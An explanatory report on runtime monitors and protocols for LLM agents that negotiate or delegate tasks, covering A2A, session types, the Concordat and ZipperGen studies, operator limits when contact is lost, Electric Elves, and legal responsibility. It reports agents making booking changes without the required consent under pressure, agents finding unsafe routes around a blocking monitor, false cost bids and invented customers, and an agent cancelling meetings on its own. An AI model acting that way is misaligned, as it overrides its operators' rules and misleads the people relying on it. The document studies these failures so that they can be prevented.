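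A designer can add a rule that no robot may enter unsafe ground and prove that the protocol obeys it, but the proof uses the map the designer had at the time. If the ground at −5 becomes unsafe after the robots lose contact, A can drive there without breaking any rule in the model.

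## Checking language-model agents' messages while they negotiate

A model checker can work through every run of a small Contract Net because each agent has only a few states and a fixed rule for what to do in each. A language-model agent can write too many different messages to check this way. If it picks each token from 100,000 possibilities, it can write 10²⁵⁰ different 50-token messages, and which one it writes depends on the whole conversation so far. A designer could instead check a simplified version of the agent with only a few states, but a proof about that version would apply to the real agent only if the two behaved the same way.

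Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, call agents based on language models "erratic" because nothing guarantees that they will behave as expected, and argue that developers should use formal methods to verify the agents' dialogue. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, recommends checks at run time where verifying the whole system in advance is impractical, as it is when the system contains a language model. A runtime monitor is a program that checks each message or action against fixed rules before it takes effect, so it doesn't need to predict what the model will write.

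Putting the rules in the model's instructions is less reliable. In *FASTRIC*, Jin (2025) described a simple maths tutor as a protocol with three states and gave it to three models at four levels of detail. DeepSeek-V3.2 got a perfect score of 1.00 for following the protocol at the three most detailed levels. ChatGPT-5's score fell from 0.90 at the third level to 0.39 at the fourth, the most detailed, so spelling out the steps more fully made it less likely to follow them.

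### What the Agent2Agent protocol fixes

A monitor is easier to build if the agents' messages have a standard form. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could delegate work to one another. More than 150 organizations support it, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*. Version 1.0, which dates from March 2026, standardizes three things that matter here:

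- Discovery: each agent can publish an agent card at a standard web address. The card lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in.
- Task states: a task can be submitted or working, or it can be waiting for input or authorization. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. (A ninth value, "unspecified", is a technical placeholder.)
- Message format: a message consists of parts, each containing text, raw data, a web link or structured data such as named fields.

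According to *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026), an agent can answer a request with a single message or open a task whose progress both sides track. The agents don't see each other's memory, tools or plans. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, some mistakes already produce errors, such as sending further messages to a task that has ended.

### What the protocol leaves open

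Suppose robot A's agent asks robot B's agent to take the task at 4, which would save A 8 and cost B 5. A2A defines how A's agent finds B's card and how B's agent reports progress. It allows a price of 20 as well as a price of 6, although A's owner would lose money at 20. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that A2A does not make negotiations efficient or protect them against misreporting.

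It also doesn't establish that B can do the work. B's owner can sign the card to show that nobody has altered it, but A's owner must still decide whether to trust the signer. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) credits A2A with a layer for shared understanding between agents, but as Ghumare notes, the card describes skills only by names, tags and examples. Deciding whether B's "site survey" includes the photographs A needs still takes a model's judgement or a hand-written table.

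Authorization in A2A is also incomplete. An agent can pause a task and ask for permission, and the request can pass up a chain of agents until it reaches a person who can decide. If that person can't be reached, the task waits. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, says in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that A2A doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it.

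A request also has no field that names the operation the sender wants. The receiving agent infers it from the text, so a monitor has nothing definite to check against a rule such as "B may take photographs but not carry cargo". AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow the sender's existing permissions, because otherwise an agent could give itself new ones by declaring them. Nobody had registered such an extension by August 2026. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) found that none of A2A's four official example extensions deals with governance.

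### Session types: which message may follow which

A session type describes a conversation as a sequence of permitted messages, with the kind of data each one carries. Take a protocol in which a manager announces a task, a robot bids, and the manager awards the task or turns the bid down. Write ? for receiving a message, ! for sending one, a full stop for "then" and a vertical bar for "or". The bidder's session type is:

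?announce(task) . ( !refuse . end | !bid(number) . ( ?reject . end | ?award . !result . end ) )

The manager's type is the same, but with ? and ! swapped, so whenever one side may send a message, the other is ready to receive it. For larger groups, a multiparty session type describes the whole conversation once, and software derives each participant's part from it.

A monitor can store the same protocol as a table:

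| Current state | Message allowed next | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Manager announces a task | Announced |
| Announced | Robot bids a number | Bid received |
| Announced | Robot refuses | End |
| Bid received | Manager rejects the bid | End |
| Bid received | Manager awards the task | Awarded |
| Awarded | Robot reports the result | End |

Suppose the manager announces the task at 4, B bids 5, and B's agent then reports that it has finished. The state is "bid received", in which only the manager may send a message, so the monitor returns B's report with an error and leaves the state unchanged. It would also stop B from sending a second, lower bid, and would reject a bid of "around five" because that isn't a number.

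If B ran an ordinary program, a type checker could find such errors by analyzing the code before it ran. A language model has no such code to analyze, so a monitor must enforce its side of the protocol during the conversation. Researchers had already built monitors for programs whose code they couldn't inspect. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) cites such work by van den Heuvel, Pérez and Dobre.

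The designer can still check the table in advance. If the last row were missing, a robot that won a task could never reach the end, and a simple search would find this. But even when the end is reachable, an agent may stop before it. If a robot wins the task and then goes silent, the monitor has no message to reject, so the protocol also needs a deadline.

A monitor can stop an agent from resending a lost message. Suppose the manager and B each have a monitor, and the radio loses the manager's award to B. The manager's monitor has moved to "awarded", while B's is still at "bid received". The manager should send the award again, but the table doesn't allow a second award, so the manager's monitor would block it. The designer must either add repeated messages to the protocol, as new rows in the table, or have separate software resend lost messages without involving the monitor.

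### Withholding actions until they are allowed

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) applies a related idea called typestate, in which the operations a program may use depend on its current state. A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a function that changes a booking. Concordat is a Python library that offers the model only the tools its protocol allows at that moment and blocks any other call before it runs. For instance, robot B's agent could get the tool for accepting a task only after a program had confirmed that the price covers the trip.

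Sikaroudi tested Concordat on customer service, not negotiation. The agents handled 50 airline tasks under a policy that required an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. Another language model played the customers. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, the customer told it to "just do it and stop asking", and said yes only if the agent asked again. The ordinary agent had the rule in its instructions and access to all the tools throughout.

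| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary | 13 of 50 (26%) | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Ordinary | 29 of 128 (23%) | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |

The differences in tasks passed are small enough to be due to chance. With cooperative customers, the ordinary Haiku agent never broke the rule, so a test without pressure would have missed the problem. Checking only the results would also have missed much of it. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still got full marks because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

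The same test for the word "yes" controlled the tools and counted the violations, so Concordat was certain to score zero violations. A customer who answered "yes, but not that one" would have unlocked the tools. The rate at which the ordinary agents broke the rule is stronger evidence. Sikaroudi confirmed it by reading 49 of the flagged changes, though in two of them the customer had said "go ahead", which might count as consent.

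A monitor can also contain mistakes. Concordat gives each agent a budget, and an agent that delegates work must transfer part of its budget to the agent receiving the work. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount to another agent. Sikaroudi corrected this in the next version.

### Message sequence charts

Checking each agent's messages separately doesn't ensure that the agents' programs fit together, and that fit matters a great deal. Hasan and BusiReddyGari cut one model's deadlock rate from about 90% to near zero by changing only the protocol. A message sequence chart shows a whole conversation, with a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) present ZipperGen, a language in which a designer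 describes such a conversation once and software then splits it into a separate program for each agent.

In one example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a human reviewer should see it. An executor carries out the plan, and an orchestrator combines the result with any review. If the orchestrator handles whichever message arrives first, the result may come before the review, and the run can get stuck. ZipperGen prevents this by having the planner send its decision to the orchestrator, which then waits for a review only if one is due. Each choice in a workflow is made by a single agent, and ZipperGen adds the messages that inform the others.

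Bollig and colleagues proved that the resulting programs can't deadlock, and checked the proof in Lean. The result also covers workflows that a language model writes while the system is running, as long as they follow the language's rules. The proof doesn't show that the plan is good, because it assumes nothing about each model call except that it returns data of the right type. It also assumes that channels deliver messages in order, so it doesn't apply directly to a radio link that loses messages.

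In this example, the executor starts without waiting for the reviewer, whose comments affect only the final summary. A designer who wants a person to approve an action has to place the approval before the action in the chart, and the software will then preserve that order.

### Bargaining with and without a monitor

Albayaydh and Zhao tested monitoring on negotiation itself. They wrote rules for bargaining and auctions as formats for A2A messages, and placed a monitor between the agents. For example, an offer had to carry the next turn number and couldn't change the deadline. The monitor sent back any message that broke a firm rule. If an offer was worse for the sender than its previous one, the monitor delivered it but flagged it as a possible sign of confusion. Such offers can also be sensible, since agents in a concession protocol are supposed to ask for less over time.

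In the first task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 points per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. The best deal gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a total of 400 points. Splitting both goods evenly gives 300, or 75% of the best total. Each row below covers 30 trials, and the last two columns include only trials that the software counted as agreements:

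| Model | Form of negotiation | Agreement | Average share of best total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format and monitor | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
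| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format and monitor | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The difference in agreement rates is weak evidence for a fixed format. For Llama 4 Scout, it is two trials out of 30. For Llama 3.1 8B, Albayaydh and Zhao read the three apparent failures and found that two were agreements the software had missed, which puts the true agreement rate at about 97%. In one of those two, an agent had stated the agreed amounts without writing the word "accept". This suggests that a fixed format has a more practical benefit in letting software tell whether the agents have a deal.

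Monitoring made the results more consistent without clearly improving the average. The spread of results fell by nearly half for Llama 3.1 8B, but the drop for Llama 4 Scout could be due to chance. The monitored agents still fell 17–22% short of the best total, although the monitor allowed every message they sent.

The second task was a sealed auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, a strategy-proof rule. Both models gave the item to the right bidder in all 30 trials. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was its exact value of 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bid matched that value only once (3.3%) and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100.

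These errors did no damage because the next bidder valued the item at only 65. If a rival had bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item the agent valued at 90, and if a rival had bid 95, a bid of 100 would have won it at a loss. Under a strategy-proof rule, bidding its true value is an agent's best strategy, but the agent can still bid the wrong amount by mistake.

In the third task, which was the closest to task allocation, three agents with private costs had six rounds to agree on who would do each of five tasks. They succeeded in 1 of 24 trials, and that agreement scored 52.2% on the study's efficiency measure. The researchers ran out of computing quota before they could run the versions with a fixed format and a monitor. They also found that their program would have given the agents the same instructions in every version, and they had kept no transcripts. The trials therefore don't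 show whether a monitor would have helped. If the agents had reported their costs honestly, ordinary software could have compared all 243 ways to divide the five tasks among them.

Thirty trials per condition is a small sample. Both models were small and old by the standards of late 2026, and each negotiated only with copies of itself.

### What valid messages can hide

A monitor can check the order of messages, their form and any limits it knows. Other problems depend on facts that the messages don't contain:

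| Problem | What a monitor needs to catch it |
|---|---|
| B reports a result before it has won the task | The protocol's order |
| B bids "around five" | The message format |
| A's agent offers 9 to avoid a trip that costs A 8 | A's price limit |
| B bids 10 for a trip that costs it 5 | B's position, route and cost formula |
| A agrees to go to 4 and B to −5, for a total of 18 | Both robots' costs, and a program to compare allocations |
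| B's agent invents another customer to get a better price | Knowledge of B's other work |

A monitor between the agents can handle the first two problems. A's owner can run a second monitor on A's side to enforce the price limit without revealing it to B. The false bid is harder to detect because only B's side has the figures needed to check it. Albayaydh and Zhao's auction format makes each bidder send a code calculated from its bid and a secret number before it reveals the bid. The code can prove that the bidder didn't change its bid later, but not that the bid was true. A monitor that had both robots' true costs could allocate the tasks itself, so the agents wouldn't need to negotiate.

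*SoK* describes a system called TemporalGuard that converts each free-text message into simple true-or-false statements, then checks rules about the past, such as "no award without an earlier bid". If the conversion is wrong, the monitor applies the right rule to the wrong facts. Such rules also can't directly express a rate, such as "B may abandon at most 5% of its last 100 tasks", because that requires a richer language that supports counting.

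Someone also has to write the rules that a monitor enforces. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that this step holds the field back. On one benchmark, only 25–34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If a rule is mistranslated, the monitor will still enforce it as written.

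### What monitoring costs

The direct costs can be modest. In Sikaroudi's tests under pressure with GPT-4.1, the Concordat agent cost $3.47 and the ordinary agent $3.13, because the Concordat agent had longer conversations. In the first run under pressure with Haiku, the Concordat agent was slightly cheaper, at $1.64 against $1.76, probably because it sent the model fewer tool descriptions. Albayaydh and Zhao didn't measure the delay or the extra tokens their monitor added. Over a poor radio link, delay could matter more than money, since every message a monitor sends back needs at least one more to replace it.

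Blocking actions can also stop agents from finishing their work, which Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review rates the evidence for most of its main claims as very uncertain, and many of those claims rest on a single study. Concordat's results were much better, but its protocol was simple and always allowed the agent to finish by asking the customer again.

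The agent didn't always take it. In 13 Haiku runs, the ordinary agent passed the task and the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of those runs, the Concordat agent transferred the customer to a human, while the ordinary agent broke the rule by making the change. Sikaroudi then added instructions telling the agent to explain the rule and ask again. The later GPT-4.1 agent made fewer transfers than the ordinary one, although the change of model may also have contributed. A robot team that has lost contact has no human to transfer a problem to, so its protocol must give a blocked agent another permitted action.

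## Limits operators set beforehand and review afterwards

An operator who is about to lose contact with the agents can leave instructions limiting what they may agree to, and can later use a record of the negotiation to review the result.

### What an operator can leave behind

Operators can limit the damage from a false bid or a bad deal by restricting the tasks and resources available to agents. CADRE's rovers choose only from a fixed list of tasks, and Starling's maneuver plans had to stay within speed limits. A runtime monitor on each robot can enforce such limits even when the robot is out of contact.

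The drawback is that the bound rules out some work. Suppose robots A and B start at positions 0 and 9 on a line, and the operator lets each travel at most 12. In the sequential auction, A wins the task at 4 first. Adding the task at −5 would bring A's travel to 13, and B would have to travel 14 to reach it, so the task stays unassigned. In the best allocation, A takes the task at −5 and B takes the one at 4, and each travels only 5. A limit for the whole team is harder to enforce, because robots out of contact can't track how much the others have used. The operator can divide the limit in advance, but one robot may then use up its share while another has some left.

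Making agents wait for contact with the operator before an action can help prevent them from carrying out an agreement the operator would have refused. If no robot may enter −5 without fresh approval, the operator has a chance to report that the ground there has become unsafe. The wait was 24 hours for Starling's engine burns, and because of such delays, this limit suits actions that nobody can undo. The operator also has to guess in advance which actions those are, and a rule about −5 doesn't help if the road to 4 closes.

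A default is what each agent does if they can't agree by a deadline. It ends bidding that would never settle, but the result may be poor. If the default sends A to 4 and B to −5, the robots travel 18 instead of 10. Lost messages can also leave the robots unsure whether they agreed. If A follows an agreement to go to −5 while B follows the default, both drive to −5 and neither goes to 4. When the agents have different owners, a default also affects the bargaining, because an owner who likes the default has no reason to concede.

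Permission that expires limits how long a robot can follow an outdated instruction. An operator can't revoke permission from a robot that can't receive messages, but the robot can act against the operator's wishes only until the permission runs out. The drawback is that if the permission lasts six hours and the link is down for eight, the robots sit idle for two. Each robot also has to check before starting a task that it can reach a safe stopping point before its permission expires. If it has agreed to do the task for another owner, stopping breaks the agreement, so the contract needs terms for withdrawal.

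A record can reveal false reports and poor agreements afterwards, but it can't prevent them while the agents are working. It takes up storage, and sending it to the operator uses contact time that the team could use to send results. The record needs more than the final allocation. If B bid 10 for a trip when the truthful bid was 5, a reviewer needs B's position at the time to see that the bid was false. If both robots drove to 4, the reviewer needs each robot's own list of winners and the messages it had received. Clocks drift, so each message should carry a serial number and the number of the last message its sender had received from each teammate. The reviewer can then tell which messages each robot had received when it sent its own. For language-model agents, the record also needs the model version and the instructions.

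### Electric Elves: agents that didn't know when to stop waiting

A research group at the University of Southern California found such limits hard to set when it let software agents run its calendar. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the system, Electric Elves, which ten people used heavily from June to December 2000. Each person had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and bid in auctions that decided who would give the next research presentation. In each bid, the agent stated whether the person was capable of presenting and willing to do so.

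The users were often away from their desks and slow to answer, though not out of contact in the way a Mars rover's operators are. Friday therefore had to choose between deciding alone, with incomplete information, and asking someone who might not reply.

In the first version, Friday learned from examples. It recorded about a dozen facts about each situation and asked the user what to do, and whether to make such decisions alone in future. From the answers, a standard learning program built two decision trees, which are sets of branching yes-or-no rules. One tree chose the action and the other decided whether to ask first. When the rules told Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time limit: if the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday acted alone. Scerri and colleagues report four of the failures that followed:

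- Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too broadly from its examples.
- Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation that he didn't want to give. It had again generalized from too few examples, and the time limit had run out.

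When the time limit expired, the decision passed to Friday by default, whether or not Friday was fit to make it. The rules ignored how much harm a mistake could do, so they treated cancelling the director's meeting the same as a harmless choice. They also treated each decision separately, so nothing stopped the fiftieth postponement. Scerri and colleagues accept that more training examples might eventually have fixed these faults, but think a very large number would have been needed.

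### When to hand a decision back

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. For example, the agent Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer comes, ask again, and then decide alone. Postponing has a downside, but it allows more time for a better decision.

To compare strategies, the model uses four quantities: the quality of each party's decision, the chance that a person answers by a given time, the cost to the team of waiting, and the cost of changing the plan. A decision made at time t is worth:

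value = quality of the decision − cost of waiting until t

If the agent has changed the plan, it also subtracts the cost of the change and counts the lower waiting cost that follows. The value of a whole strategy is the average over all the times at which an answer might come. From this, Scerri and colleagues derive a rule for taking a decision back. The agent should stop waiting when:

expected cost of further waiting > quality of the person's decision − quality of the agent's own

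A fixed limit on how long a robot waits for its operator doesn't adjust to how much harm the delay does. Suppose the operator takes ten more minutes on average to answer, however long the robot has already waited, and the operator's decision is worth 20 points more than the robot's. If each minute of waiting loses 1 point, the expected loss from further waiting is always 10 points, so the robot should keep waiting until the operator answers. If daylight starts to fail and each minute loses 3 points, the expected loss rises to 30, and the robot should decide for itself.

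If the link is broken and the next contact is an hour away, waiting loses at least 60 points even at the lower rate, so the robot should act at once. But if a mistake could destroy the robot, the operator's decision might be worth 200 points more, and the robot should wait.

Scerri and colleagues calculated values for simple strategies in the meeting system. These are three of the cases:

| Situation | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
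|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses in the third column come from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so the ranking is more informative than their size. Asking the user first helped a lot when the user was nearby, but not at all when the user was away and many people were waiting.

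The working system used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. It chose an action for each of 2,800 states of a meeting and set an infinite penalty for a fourth postponement, which ruled out another run of 50. Unexpectedly, Friday asked most often when the penalty for rescheduling was moderate. When the penalty was low, mistakes mattered little, and when it was very high, Friday could safely decide not to reschedule.

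Users could also impose absolute rules. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and some required their agents to ask them in certain situations. The planning program then avoided any earlier action that might lead to a forbidden state. These rules are the part of the system most like an operator's limits, because they hold even if the estimates of cost and quality are wrong.

### How the second version did

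Over seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays without asking. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four failures happened again, and the remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. These results are encouraging, but the researchers tested the system on themselves and didn't run the old and new methods side by side. Some people also adapted to the agents by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

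The group also held seven auctions for presentations. The agents settled five, and a person settled the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. In one of the five, the winning bid described the presenter as willing but not capable. Scerri and colleagues see this as flexibility, but a supervisor might equally have refused the agreement. They kept people involved partly because agents that each behaved responsibly might still pick the same person every week.

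The researchers suspected that three lines of code could replace the planning program for deciding when to close an auction, so they later used the logs to replay three auctions with both. The program closed them with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time remaining, and the short rule closed them with 26%, 20% and 23%. A record that includes when each bid arrived therefore lets people test what a different rule would have done. Records also need checking. The published list of results, for example, dates the auctions to 2001, although the system ran them in 2000.

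The model depends on an agent being able to estimate roughly how good its own decisions are. Friday could do this because it knew it was unsure where its user was. Robot A has no such warning about the ground at −5, because the old map looks as reliable as before, so it would rate its decision highly and go. When a robot can't tell that it is missing a fact, the operator needs a fixed rule that applies however confident the robot is.

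### Delegation from one AI agent to another

Electric Elves had one agent for each person. Today an agent may pass part of its job to another agent, which passes part of that to a third. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, argues that existing methods for dividing up work rely on simple heuristics, which can't adapt to changes or cope well with unexpected failures. The paper treats delegation as a series of decisions in which the parties must settle who does the task, who has authority, who is responsible and accountable, where each role ends, what the delegator intends and why either side should trust the other. Either side can be a person or an AI agent.

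*AESP* (2026), a proposal for agents that handle money, counts nine requirements in this framework, including monitoring, permission handling, proof that the task is complete, and rollback (undoing what an agent has done). It also notes that Tomašev and colleagues don't specify how to implement them. That gap becomes serious when a robot loses contact, because nobody can monitor a robot that can't transmit, and no one can take back a chemical it has already added to a tank. An operator could still use the list before a mission to find out which requirements could no longer be met if the link failed.

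Other proposals concentrate on permissions. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a person signs a digital credential that ties one agent to its owner and states what the agent may do. In the paper's example, Alice allows an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission then expires automatically, and Alice can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. If the agent or its trading partners have lost contact, they may not learn of the revocation, so the spending cap and the end time are the main protection.

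*Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation along a chain of agents as a contract, with limits on time and on the resources an agent can reach. It contrasts this with OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard in which a user's consent produces a fixed access token. Narrowing permissions at each step keeps an agent from passing on powers it never had, but it doesn't limit total spending. If agent A may spend 8 and lets two helpers spend up to 8 each, neither helper has more authority than A, but together they can spend 16. The software has to subtract each grant from what A has left, as Concordat does with its budgets.

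More detailed permissions could rule out more bad bargains, but writing them takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save.

### Who answers for a bargain nobody approved

Suppose A and B have different owners, and their agents agree, without any person's approval, that A will go to −5. The ground there has become unsafe, and A slides down a slope and injures someone, even though neither agent broke a rule.

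The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it. Nobody, including its maker, can fully predict a machine that learns from experience, so nobody meets that condition for some of its actions. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued similarly that blaming the programmer or the commander for an autonomous weapon's choice would be unfair if neither could control it, and that blaming the weapon makes no sense because nobody can punish it. Bargaining widens the gap because the outcome depends on two agents and each owner controls at most one.

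Critics reply that the operator made the earlier decision to send the robots out under those limits, and that anyone who releases a machine knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour has chosen to take a risk. This argument is convincing when the operator could have expected that kind of harm, such as a robot driving onto bad ground. It is weaker when two agents that each behaved well in testing cause harm only in combination.

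Another reply is that the law can decide who pays without finding anyone to blame. Many legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful, and could treat fleet owners the same way. That would compensate the injured person and give owners a reason to set tighter limits, although it leaves open whether anyone did wrong. It also risks creating what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the blame falls on the nearest person even if they had little control.

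Official statements usually do no more than name a responsible person. A US defence official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself." *AESP* similarly gives a human final authority over an agent's money. An injured person can learn from such rules whom to sue, but not whether the person named could have prevented the harm.

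Limits and records make it easier to decide who is responsible for a bad result. If A's owner never restricted where A could go, the owner can be held responsible for that omission. If B's agent lied about its costs to push the job onto A, the record may show it, and B's owner can be held responsible. The hardest case is when the limits were reasonable, the reports were honest and the result was still bad. For such cases, the owners can probably do no more than agree in advance on who pays.

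### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these overseers must be able to understand what the system can do, override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically.

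Neither duty applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment now in force moved the start date for systems listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the date for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

Many of the systems described so far would fall outside these duties. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and dividing work among machines isn't on the Annex III list. The list does include allocating tasks to employees based on their behaviour or personal traits, so a modern version of Electric Elves might be covered if an employer used it to choose presenters that way.

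Article 14 has no rule for lost contact. On a strict reading, nobody can effectively oversee a system they can't reach, so a high-risk system would have to stop when its link fails. On a looser reading, limits set in advance, with an automatic safe stop, might be enough for a short interruption, because the article says oversight should suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The looser reading is harder to defend for a team of agents designed to work alone for days, because the article refers to people overseeing the system during use. Until the duty applies and regulators or courts interpret it, a provider can't be sure which reading they will accept.

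### What the US directive on weapons requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy, and the 2023 text doesn't contain it either. The official who spoke to NOTUS nevertheless said that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive.

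The directive's limits on time and place are the closest it comes to a rule for lost contact. A weapon must complete an engagement within the period and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A weapon without a link can't get that input, so it has to stop. But a weapon still within its limits may continue without contact, so the limits replace much of the supervision.

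The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be unable to choose new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version omits this explicit requirement, but the change may matter less than it seems because the directive still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. A weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link fails would count as autonomous, and most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

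Some defensive weapons are exempt from that review if an operator supervises them and can intervene before they do unacceptable damage. A weapon designed to keep working without a communications link would have trouble meeting that condition. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that both versions list degraded communications among the causes of failure, so designers must also plan for losing the link.

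The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so a team of scout drones could divide up a search area without falling under it. This exclusion becomes a problem if the scouts also negotiate which armed drone should act on what they find. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

*Defining Autonomy* also reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in July. Anyone designing a weapon to the 2023 wording would need to check whether a newer version has replaced it.
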